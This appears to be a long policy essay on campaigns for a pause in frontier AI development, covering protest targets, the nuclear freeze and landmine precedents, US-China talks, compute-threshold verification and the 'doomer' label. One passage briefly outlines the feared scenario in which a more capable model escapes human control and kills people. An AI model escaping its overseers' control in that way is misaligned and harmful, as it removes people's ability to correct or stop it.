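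A good secondary target for an AI campaign would have power over the companies, be easy to disrupt and have little to lose by agreeing. Customers have power over the companies only if they act together. A company may notice if a million people cancel their subscriptions, but many would switch to a rival's chatbot, so their money would stay in the industry. Shoppers in 1998 could choose almost identical food without genetically modified ingredients, whereas people who use AI every day would have to give up something they find useful. Free users have no payments to withhold.

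Investors have more power, but a pause would cost them a lot. They bought Anthropic's shares expecting it to keep growing. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI, so a halt could cause large losses even for a pension fund whose managers fear human extinction. Companies can also avoid pressure from stock-market investors by staying private. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

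Chip suppliers would be the most effective secondary target if anyone could persuade them. Frontier companies depend on a handful of firms, such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and couldn't easily train larger models without those firms' newest chips. But Nvidia would be giving up its main business if it stopped supplying them, whereas supermarkets that stopped selling modified soya still had thousands of other products to sell. Campaigners would do better to press the governments that license chip exports than to press Nvidia.

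AI companies' staff are the closest equivalent to the supermarkets. Companies can't replace their best researchers quickly, and many of those researchers already think the race is dangerous. Employee pressure has worked before. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and that June the company said it wouldn't renew the contract.

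Recent experience is less encouraging. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's attempt to stop Google from making another deal with the military. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He also appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. He doesn't think Dean, who still works at Google, used his influence to stop the deal.

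Employees' financial stakes in AI companies make them harder for campaigns to recruit. Pho notes that Anthropic's stock market debut created a new group of "paper millionaires" in San Francisco, and a halt could wipe out much of what they had just gained. A researcher who resigns may also join a competitor and speed up its work. The 1,200 employees who signed the July petition risked little, because their own chief executives had signed it or, in OpenAI's case, helped with the wording. They would cause their employers enormous disruption if they refused to train the next model until the companies made a binding conditional pledge, but no campaign has come close to organising such a refusal.

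### Protesting at a company to move a government

Campaigners don't have to choose between companies and governments. The Birmingham boycotts hurt shop owners, but they also influenced the federal government. According to ArcaMax, President Kennedy admitted that the disruption "had made the executive branch act faster" and was forcing Congress to consider legislation. He proposed a civil rights bill in June 1963. In *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, Banerjee, Young and Schwartz studied how the federal government distributed anti-poverty money in the South between 1965 and 1968. They argue that disrupting businesses that opposed the programme was an effective way to influence it, though most scholars and activists emphasise pressure on officials.

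This works because business owners who are losing money want a settlement, and politicians listen to them. AI protests haven't yet cost companies enough to make them want to settle. But protesters can still rally outside a company's office to press demands on the government. At Irreplaceable's October rally outside OpenAI, KQED saw signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", though the demand was for Congress to act. A company's logo makes a better news picture than a congressional district office, and it reminds the audience whom to blame.

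The occupation of OpenAI's Washington office that August linked the company to politicians more directly. More than 30 students entered the building where OpenAI has a lobbying office and held up signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that they stayed for two hours before police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, a group opposed to AI companies, organised the protest as one of many in more than 20 states. They demanded that politicians "Dump Big Tech", which OpenAI could not do itself.

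It made sense for "Dump Big Tech" to blame companies like OpenAI but put pressure on the senators who take their money. If voters dislike OpenAI, taking its money hurts a senator politically, even if the company loses nothing. But the campaign didn't demand a pause. One of the organisers talked about jobs, drinking water and elections, and a senator could return every donation and still vote against any limit on AI development.

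After Amodei and Altman called for government help to pace AI, Stop the AI Race announced a march from OpenAI to Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall and invited the companies' employees to join. Trazzi said the federal government hadn't answered the two executives, so the marchers would ask the mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause. The group had spent months asking executives for a promise and was now using the executives' statements to press officials.

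Campaigners could also ask each executive to endorse a particular law. An executive would lose much less by doing this than by stopping alone, because the law would stop his competitors too. Amodei's November essay already sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Huamani reports that OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety requirements.

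The companies might write the law to suit themselves, as Karpf and Sacks both suspect from different standpoints. Campaigners can reduce this risk by choosing the bill before they approach a company. If Altman then endorsed a pause that also bound Anthropic, Google and xAI, a senator who opposed the bill could no longer claim to be protecting OpenAI from ruin.

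## How can protesters in one country win a worldwide halt?

No government can grant a global pause alone, because each can bind only the companies on its own territory. A law that stopped Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would not stop companies in China. If one country halts, companies elsewhere may overtake its own. Protesters also have almost no influence over foreign governments. A large enough protest in London might frighten a British minister, but Xi Jinping does not depend on British voters.

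Suppose Alpha is in California and Beta is in Hangzhou. If American protesters get everything they want from Congress, Alpha will stop, and the risk of catastrophe will fall from 10% to 9%. Lowering it to 1% requires stopping Beta too, but that is up to the Chinese government, which Americans don't elect.

### Which causes cross borders

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a "boomerang" in which people whose own government ignores them appeal to allies abroad, who get other governments to press it. In the 1970s, relatives of people abducted by Argentina's military regime appealed to the generals without success. But human rights groups publicised their testimony abroad, and the United States cut military aid.

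Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns cross borders most easily when vulnerable people have suffered bodily harm and a short, clear chain of causes links that harm to someone responsible. Few people will defend torture, even across cultures that disagree about much else. Demands for equal legal rights also work well across borders. Keck and Sikkink thought, as Gamson did, that problems with purely structural causes were much harder to campaign on.

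The risk of extinction from AI does badly on this test. In the feared scenario, a company trains a model that turns out more capable than expected, somebody connects it to important systems, and it escapes control and kills people. Sceptics dispute every link in this chain, and nobody has yet suffered the harm. The consent argument shortens the chain, because the company's gamble is itself the wrong, but the bodily harm is still only a risk. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot fits far better, but it leads to a demand for safer chatbots rather than a pause.

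The boomerang strategy also needs people in the target country to start it. In Argentina, for example, mothers supplied the names and photographs of their missing children. A Western pause campaign has no comparable partner in China, where the authorities would be unlikely to tolerate one.

Keck and Sikkink worked mainly from case studies, so their finding describes what has usually worked and doesn't rule out exceptions. Hall et al., reviewing later research, say scholars have credited activist networks with helping to control weapons and to overturn the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear war was another future catastrophe that would kill almost everyone. Protests against it drew bigger crowds than most causes with living victims, although people had already seen photographs of Hiroshima.

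### Forsberg's freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted their own government to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Opponents could easily reply that the Soviet Union would keep building and America would fall behind. In a speech that December, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told the groups to demand a halt by both countries. She said that if they did, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". The historian Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, treats this speech as the start of the freeze movement.

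Making the nuclear freeze bilateral answered the charge of unilateral disarmament, because America would stop only if the Soviet Union did. The freeze also didn't require either country to disarm. Their arsenals were roughly equal, so both could stop where they were without falling behind, and negotiate reductions later.

Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed an end to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Anyone could understand this demand to stop. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, quotes Forsberg's view that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved "technical and quantitative arguments".

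She and the activist George Sommaripa planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organisations, then Middle America, before entering electoral politics. Some supporters didn't wait and, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, put a freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. Local activists, including Randy Kehler, who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War, hurried to campaign for it. Lovely reports that 59% of voters in three state Senate districts approved it, although Ronald Reagan carried those districts on the same day. Wittner reports that 59 of 62 towns voted in favour.

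The leaders worked hard to look respectable. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St Louis, in the middle of the country. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. Campaigners also took a petition with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

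That autumn, ten states and dozens of cities and counties voted on freeze questions. The votes covered about a third of the American electorate according to Wittner, and 30% according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Together they were the largest referendum on a single issue the country had held. Among the states, the freeze lost only in Arizona.

### How a worldwide aim became a local one

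| Local or national act | Who could grant it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot question in western Massachusetts, November 1980 | Voters in three state Senate districts | 59% in favour |
| Town meetings in Vermont, March 1982 | Residents | 159 of 180 meetings in favour |
| Ballot questions, autumn 1982 | Voters in ten states, Washington DC and 37 cities and counties | Passed in nine states and all but three of the other places |
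| Council resolutions, by November 1983 | Local councillors | More than 370 city and 71 county councils in favour |
| Resolution in the House, spring 1983 | Representatives | Passed |
| Resolution in the Senate, 1983 | Senators | Defeated |

None of these votes could impose a freeze. New Jersey's referendum, for example, was nonbinding and only asked voters whether they supported a mutual freeze. But the resolutions gave campaigners a demand that their own town could grant. A Vermonter could propose one at her town meeting, argue for it and win it the same day. Each victory then gave the local representative in Congress a reason to worry.

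This answers much of the difficulty about years without victory. The freeze campaign had a demand as remote as PauseAI's and still gave its members hundreds of wins in three years. A group in Ohio could ask its city council to pass something similar:

"This council calls on the President to propose to China an immediate, mutual and verified halt to building more capable general AI systems."

A council that passes a resolution supporting a halt shows a member of Congress that ordinary local politicians don't find the idea absurd, though the resolution doesn't itself make AI safer. Irreplaceable tells supporters that people "walked out in 1982" and that it's now their turn. It also directed each volunteer to the nearest site of its October walkout. But a walkout involves no vote, so it doesn't put local politicians on record as a council resolution does.

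### Did the freeze work?

Congress never bound Reagan to a freeze. The House rejected one by two votes in August 1982 and passed a softened version the next spring, but the Republican Senate voted it down. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. He never negotiated a freeze, and military spending rose by half under him. Journalists lost interest after 1983, and by the late 1980s the campaign had faded from view. In an interview held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a speaker describes activists asking why the freeze had worked as a movement but hadn't ended the arms race.

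Wittner argues that the campaign nevertheless achieved a great deal. The White House feared it enough to set up a special body to regain control of the debate. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* identifies this body as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that nuclear weapons be abolished. Wittner also credits peace campaigners with influencing Mikhail Gorbachev, who met them often and said his thinking had absorbed their demands.

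Other historians give the marchers less credit. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons since long before the marches. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) attributes his change of course largely to his alarm in late 1983 that the superpowers might have come close to an accidental war. Gorbachev also had his own reasons, including an economy that could hardly afford the arms race.

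Reagan's remark about arms control remaining "an issue" is good evidence that public pressure reached him, but that pressure probably explains his change of tone better than it explains the treaties. The first big treaty, which abolished medium-range missiles, came in December 1987, more than five years after the march and only after the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted it. Irreplaceable's page leaves out those years when it says that a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". For an AI campaigner, the cautious lesson is that a movement can make its own government readier to negotiate but still has to wait for a willing leader on the other side.

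### Why not do without the great powers?

The campaign against landmines won a ban treaty without waiting for every country to agree. Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The cause fitted Keck and Sikkink's finding almost perfectly, because when a farmer or a child steps on a mine and loses a leg, everyone can see what caused the injury and ask which army laid the mine. Formal disarmament talks stalled because they needed every country's agreement, so in October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa in a little over a year and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

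The mine ban treaty still did a lot of good, because a country that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer whatever China does. Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops worked without American agreement for much the same reason. The treaty also stigmatized mines, which affected some countries that hadn't joined. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991.

An AI pause doesn't have this property. If 150 countries with no frontier AI companies signed a ban tomorrow, Alpha and Beta would carry on and the risk would still be 10%. Kenya can protect its people from Kenyan landmines by giving them up, but giving up superintelligence would leave them just as exposed to one built in America.

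Stigma might also be a weaker force against AI than against landmines. Generals could do without mines fairly easily, and few companies depended on selling them. Even so, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the mine ban treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Governments think AI is worth far more than mines, so they may be even less willing to give it up while a rival keeps it.

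PauseAI cites two other treaties, on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and points out that a few countries often start a treaty and others join later. CFCs are the closer comparison to AI, because private companies made and sold them for profit. The 1987 ozone treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, while a company that wants superintelligence has no substitute for it.

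A small coalition could still matter if it included countries that AI chip production depends on. The chips that Nvidia designs and Taiwan's TSMC makes depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of these firms stopped, the whole industry would. The Netherlands therefore has a power over AI that Canada never had over landmines, since Russia could always make its own. But a supply cut wouldn't switch off the chips that companies already own, and Taiwan would be reluctant to offend the United States, which it relies on for defence.

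### "What about China?"

Western campaigners for a pause soon hear this question, often from people who mean that China would overtake a country that stopped alone. PauseAI largely agrees, which is why it wants an international pause. The bill from Sanders and Casar is more vulnerable to this objection, because it would stop American companies before China had agreed to anything. It takes the unilateral approach that Forsberg persuaded the peace groups to abandon. Michaël Trazzi's revised pledge, under which American companies would stop only if China did too, is much closer to her freeze.

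The objection is also weaker against a short halt than a long one. If American companies are eight months ahead, they could stop for six months and still be in front, but an indefinite pause would use up the lead.

Some people who ask this question mean that China would never agree. Xi has at least been asking for talks about safety, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners can reasonably reply that no American president has proposed a halt, so nobody knows whether China would accept one.

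But an AI freeze would be harder to negotiate than Forsberg's because it would preserve an American lead, whereas hers preserved a rough balance. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, a halt should appeal to Washington, but Beijing would be agreeing to stay second. It might want something in return, such as access to chips for medicine and industry, but the United States was tightening its chip controls the same week Bessent spoke.

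The hardest question is whether China would cheat, and Chinese officials can ask the same about the United States. Disagreements over inspections have prevented halts before. In the early 1960s, talks on a complete nuclear test ban broke down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians would allow only three. Forsberg learned of this while working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, and wondered why they hadn't settled on five.

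Satellites could see missile silos, but a building full of AI chips looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The Sanders and Casar bill sets its threshold at a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A modern chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might average 40% of that, so the run would take roughly 2,900 chips 100 days. The chips would use about as much electricity as 3,000 American homes. The run would be too big to hide in a garage but easy to hide in a commercial data centre with 100,000 chips. Better methods will also let companies do more with fewer operations, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold.

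Inspectors would therefore need to enter the data centres or fit devices that record what the chips are doing. Tracking where new chips go would be easier because few companies make them. A halt seems checkable in principle, but only if both countries allow intrusions that neither has yet offered to accept.

### How models differ from missiles

Governments owned the warheads that Forsberg wanted to freeze, so Reagan and a Soviet leader could have ordered the halt. But private companies build frontier AI, so an American president who reached a deal with Xi would still need the legal power to enforce it on firms that can afford to fight it in court. That is a reason to want something like the Sanders and Casar bill, even if it shouldn't take effect alone. Beijing may find it easier to control its companies.

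People also use AI for everyday tasks such as homework, which was never true of nuclear missiles. A nuclear freeze would have saved taxpayers money, and the theme of the New York march was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". Halting AI would cost investors a great deal and could delay cures for disease. If the halt covered only *more capable* systems, people could still use the chatbots they have, and campaigners should probably say so more often.

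The freeze campaign also had only one rival country to name. Today most of the leading AI companies are American and compete with one another as well as with China, and a third country could fund its own laboratory if the United States and China both stopped. This makes a lasting halt harder to police, but a halt could still begin with an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which would cover nearly all the frontier companies that exist now.

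### Whom could campaigners ask?

Trump and Xi have talked about AI several times in 2026. Their May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the purpose of the dialogue only as exchanging views. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought such working groups could stop disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

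Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account mentioned no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls also remained open.

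Bessent did say that Trump and Xi had agreed on one limit, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. Rivals can evidently agree on a rule when neither loses an advantage by it, but a halt would require both to give up the chance to win.

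These talks weaken the claim that nobody can discuss AI with China. They also mean that, in public at least, the government most opposed to global rules is the US government, which American protesters can vote out. An American campaigner who hears "What about China?" can answer that her president should propose a mutual halt to Xi and see whether he agrees. The two presidents were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

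British campaigners have a different opportunity, because Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it, which don't include a pause. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. Burnham spoke nine days after PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street, but his office attributed his concern to briefings from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies.

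The compact could also give governments a reason to wait. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. If every government waits for an agreement first, none will legislate. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, and the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block anything he considered global regulation.

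Still, Burnham can decide what Britain puts in the first draft. His first guardrail requires that people be able to step in when AI goes wrong, but it doesn't specify what happens if a developer can't show that they could. Campaigners could ask him to add a sentence requiring such a developer to stop building more capable systems until it can. That would be a conditional pause in the government's own terms. He could agree without waiting for Xi or Trump, and anyone could check the published draft to see whether he had. Manchester's city councillors could be the first to vote for the proposal.

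## Does the "doomer" label keep people from joining?

People who think AI may well cause human extinction are called "doomers", a name that few of them chose and that is seldom a compliment. Someone who agrees with everything a pause campaign asks for may still not want her colleagues to see her on its march. If the label puts off potential recruits, that would help explain why so many people tell pollsters they want strict limits on AI but so few campaign for them.

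### From oil to AI

The word "doomer" predates most people's worries about AI. Barry Popik, who traces the origins of American expressions, found a rare use from 1979. It caught on in 2005 on an internet message board about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then decline. There, a doomer was someone who expected the decline to cause a recession or depression. But some expected far worse, and Toby Hemenway described peak oil writing as sprinkled with predictions that billions would die and civil order would collapse. Then American companies learned to extract oil from shale, and production kept rising, so people had already used the word for believers in a failed prediction before they applied it to AI.

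In 2018 users of the forum 4chan gave the name "doomer" to a cartoon of a young man in a black beanie who smokes, stays up all night and has given up on the world. Climate scientists complain about "doomers" who say it is too late to prevent disaster. Both kinds of doomer are fatalists. Pause campaigners are not, since a fatalist would have no reason to organise a march. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Foot that without a pause a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic". But he added, "I don't think we will go extinct", because he expects people to realise how dangerous AI is and stop building it.

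The AI safety community helped the "doomer" label stick by joking about "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, The Economist described the fight as between "doomers" and "boomers".

Much of the name-calling comes from people who want AI development to continue quickly. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to NonZero Newsletter, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, linked the April 2026 attack on Altman's home to "the Doomers", whose view of humanity he called "very, very negative and dark". Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo objected that AI executives had spread the warnings of doom themselves, partly to sell their products, and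 were now telling everyone else to calm down.

A few people cheerfully accept the "doomer" label. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who believes AI is likely to end in catastrophe, hosts a show called Doom Debates. British campaigners for women's votes similarly adopted "suffragette", which a Daily Mail journalist coined in 1906 to mock them. Other people use "doomer" without malice for lack of a better word, since "AI pessimist" has never caught on.

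### What the word accuses people of

Calling someone a doomer can mean that they are irrational, part of an odd subculture, or dangerous, and a campaign needs a different answer to each accusation.

The charge of irrationality is the easiest to answer because so many experts share the fear. Hundreds of executives and researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so sceptics can't credibly say that only cranks believe in the risk, though they can still say that campaigners exaggerate it.

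Expert support does little to counter the charge that the movement is odd. Transformer described the crowd at Stop the AI Race's march in March 2026 as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke that depends on knowing that GPUs are the chips used to train AI. The investor Marc Andreessen had called the worry about AI risk a "cult" in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Many of the field's early researchers and donors did come from one small movement, effective altruism, which uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that most of the public's response to this community is "Who are you guys?" People who accept that AI could kill them might still not join a march that they feel is for somebody else.

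Lehane portrayed doomers as dangerous. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of PauseAI and Stop AI, went further and wrote that rhetoric about existential risk had shaped the suspect's "long radicalization process". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) doesn't quote her as blaming doomers in particular.

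Campaigners sometimes make this charge easier to believe. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

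### T-shirts as evidence

In September 2026, critics also charged that the protests were fake. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, shared a post about a march past OpenAI and Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall. In the post, Leslie Eastman of the conservative site Legal Insurrection compared the marchers' warnings to earlier "mass hysteria events" and thought the "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" suggested something other than a grassroots movement.

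This is weak evidence, because fifty custom T-shirts at $15 each cost $750, which a few friends could raise among themselves. The march drew a few dozen people, next to a technology conference with more than 40,000 attendees, and anyone funding a fake movement would presumably have paid for a larger crowd. If matching shirts make campaigners look like a public relations firm, they also have no safe way to present themselves, since home-made signs about GPUs make them look like a cult.

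It is still reasonable to ask who pays for a campaign. Wealthy donors fund much of AI safety, and Andreessen has dismissed the field's public outreach as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money". But PauseAI built its groups with less than $600,000 in total. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had raised more than $75 million, at least 125 times as much.

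### How a name could keep someone at home

The sociologist Erving Goffman observed in *Stigma* (1963) that people who associate with a discredited person share some of the discredit. A teacher who goes to one PauseAI meeting may worry that her friends will see her as "one of those doomers", even if she agrees with only half of what she heard. That worry may keep her away even when nobody in the staff room would have joked about it.

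Some people have more to lose from being labeled a doomer. If a civil servant's colleagues decide she is one, they may discount her advice on everything else. Some PauseAI activists believe many people close to power privately share their fears but can't say so without losing goodwill. These activists think each news story about a protest makes it a little easier for such people to speak.

The "doomer" label can also hide how many people want a pause in AI development. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in an office want one, and each would say so if they thought half their colleagues agreed. But the only time the subject came up, somebody joked about doomers, so each of the 60 guesses that just 30 colleagues agree. They all keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the guess.

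People can underestimate public support for a cause on a very large scale, as Americans have with climate policy. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality* (2022). Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but respondents guessed, on average, that only 37% to 43% did. In a separate experiment, Peter Andre and colleagues found that Americans who learned how many others were trying to fight climate change gave slightly more to a climate charity.

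Correcting the mistake won't necessarily bring more people to a march, though. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some Hong Kong students how many other students planned to join a coming pro-democracy march. Those who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they no longer felt needed. A pause campaign might therefore do better to tell people that most of the country agrees with them than that a huge crowd is already coming.

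### What people think of activists

Nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment on the effect of the word "doomer". The closest evidence concerns activists in general. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues asked why people who want social change often avoid those who campaign for it.

The researchers first asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. The answers were mostly unflattering, with "man-hating" and "unhygienic" common for feminists, and "tree-hugger" and "hippie" for environmentalists. In another study, 62 undergraduates were less keen to befriend an activist who staged protest rallies than one who used milder methods, such as raising money at social events.

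The last experiment tested whether this dislike affected what people would do. The researchers gave 140 Americans the same article about climate change and the need to live more sustainably. One group read that its author was an environmentalist who held rallies outside chemical laboratories, another that he organised fundraising events, and a third learned nothing about his activism. Those who read about the rallies, which fit the stereotype of an activist, were less inclined than the others to recycle or take similar steps.

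This is discouraging for protest organizers, but the samples were small, and the researchers measured interest in greener habits rather than in joining a protest. The experiment also varied what the author did and didn't test the effect of a label. If its results carry over to AI, PauseAI's rallies would put some people off even if nobody had ever said "doomer". To test the word itself, researchers could show two groups the same report of a march, with "doomers" in one version and "campaigners" in the other, and count how many people in each group signed up.

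### The quarrel inside AI safety

Some people who want exactly what PauseAI wants think it should stop protesting. One critic argues that the public increasingly sees activists as people who attack paintings, block roads and lie about their opponents. The critic accepts that PauseAI does none of this, but says its banners and slogans look like those of groups that do. The critic therefore thinks that protests make the public distrust AI safety, and that donors should fund almost anything else. When a PauseAI protester asked for evidence, the critic admitted to relying on an impression of the public mood.

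The protester, by contrast, said that British people see marches nearly every week and that those who disagree with the marchers mostly discuss the cause. Some think PauseAI is naive, some raise technical objections, and a few suspect that it works for Elon Musk, but hardly anybody seems to think it is evil. Politicians also ask lobbyists why nobody is protesting if the danger is so serious, and a campaign that avoided marches to protect its reputation would have no answer.

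One critic argued that the protests came too early. Climate activists could point to a scientific consensus, whereas AI researchers still disagreed about the risk of extinction, so people who blocked a company's door over it would look like a caricature of doomsayers. The critic compared this to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. A supporter of a pause answered that the late 1980s would be a fairer comparison. NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, and the consensus grew stronger over the following years, partly because people treated the subject as urgent.

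The critic also worried that if campaigners predict catastrophe within five years and nothing happens, the public may ignore them when the danger does come, much as it stopped listening to warnings about peak oil. Campaigners can reply that a 10% risk means disaster probably won't happen, and that an airline with those odds would never be allowed to fly. That is a good argument, but few people will remember the percentage when the five years are up, so organisers will have less to explain if they avoid giving dates.

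Transformer proposes changing who does the talking. It argues that the field deliberately kept the public out because its members trusted experts and private meetings and feared that publicity would start a race. Researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, and the main complaints were that it was too theoretical and too insular. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own neighbours. Singh's eight-week programme trains people who already make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

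This would do more than a better slogan to counter the charge that the movement is odd. If a woman first hears about the risk from her sister-in-law, who coaches football and doesn't read philosophy blogs, the label "doomer" won't seem to fit. But the sister-in-law will probably want to talk about the chatbots her children use and the data centre behind the school, which is why Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would neglect the risk of extinction.

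### Who is watching?

Protesters may face monitoring as well as ridicule. On 9 September 2026 The American Prospect reported, based on job advertisements and a podcast, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. In August Anthropic had offered between $180,000 and $230,000 for an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats that included terrorism, crime and activism.

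The podcast was a 2025 interview with members of Anthropic's security staff. Keon Ellison recalled that protest organisers moved their event forward while an executive was visiting a major city. Samdesk, which sends clients early warnings of disruption, gave Anthropic about an hour's notice, and the security team took the executive in through a hotel's service entrance. One security manager said the aim was "proactive and predictive and preventative" management of threats.

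Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) makes this sound more sinister than the evidence supports. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) is more careful, despite its title. It notes that the advertisement doesn't treat every activist as a threat, and that nothing in the podcast shows Anthropic investigating individual protesters or reporting them to the police. There is also no evidence that Anthropic used its own AI to watch the protest.

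Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. Its closest answer is a July statement to the Wall Street Journal about tracking worrying behaviour. Few people would object to such tracking after the previous year's threats, but Anthropic didn't explain in the statement why activism belongs on the same list as terrorism, or what a peaceful protester would have to do to get a file.

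Companies also have reasons to report too many people to the police. Common Dreams describes a man who told Anthropic's chatbot he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police but didn't give them the transcripts. The man later said he had been joking, and the police made no arrest. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent could be liable if a crime follows. He also thought that as AI companies "become more hated", they would feel pressure to report people who shouldn't be targeted.

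Monitoring could deter lawful protesters, particularly immigrants or anyone hoping to work in technology. It could also anger people, since a company tracking its critics is a more concrete wrong than a company contributing to "race dynamics". There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

### What happened in September

Sign-ups to PauseAI UK that same month came close to a test of whether the label keeps people from joining. By 18 September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger gave his 10% estimate, tens of thousands of people had signed up, according to Foot. Miller said the group had grown fairly steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

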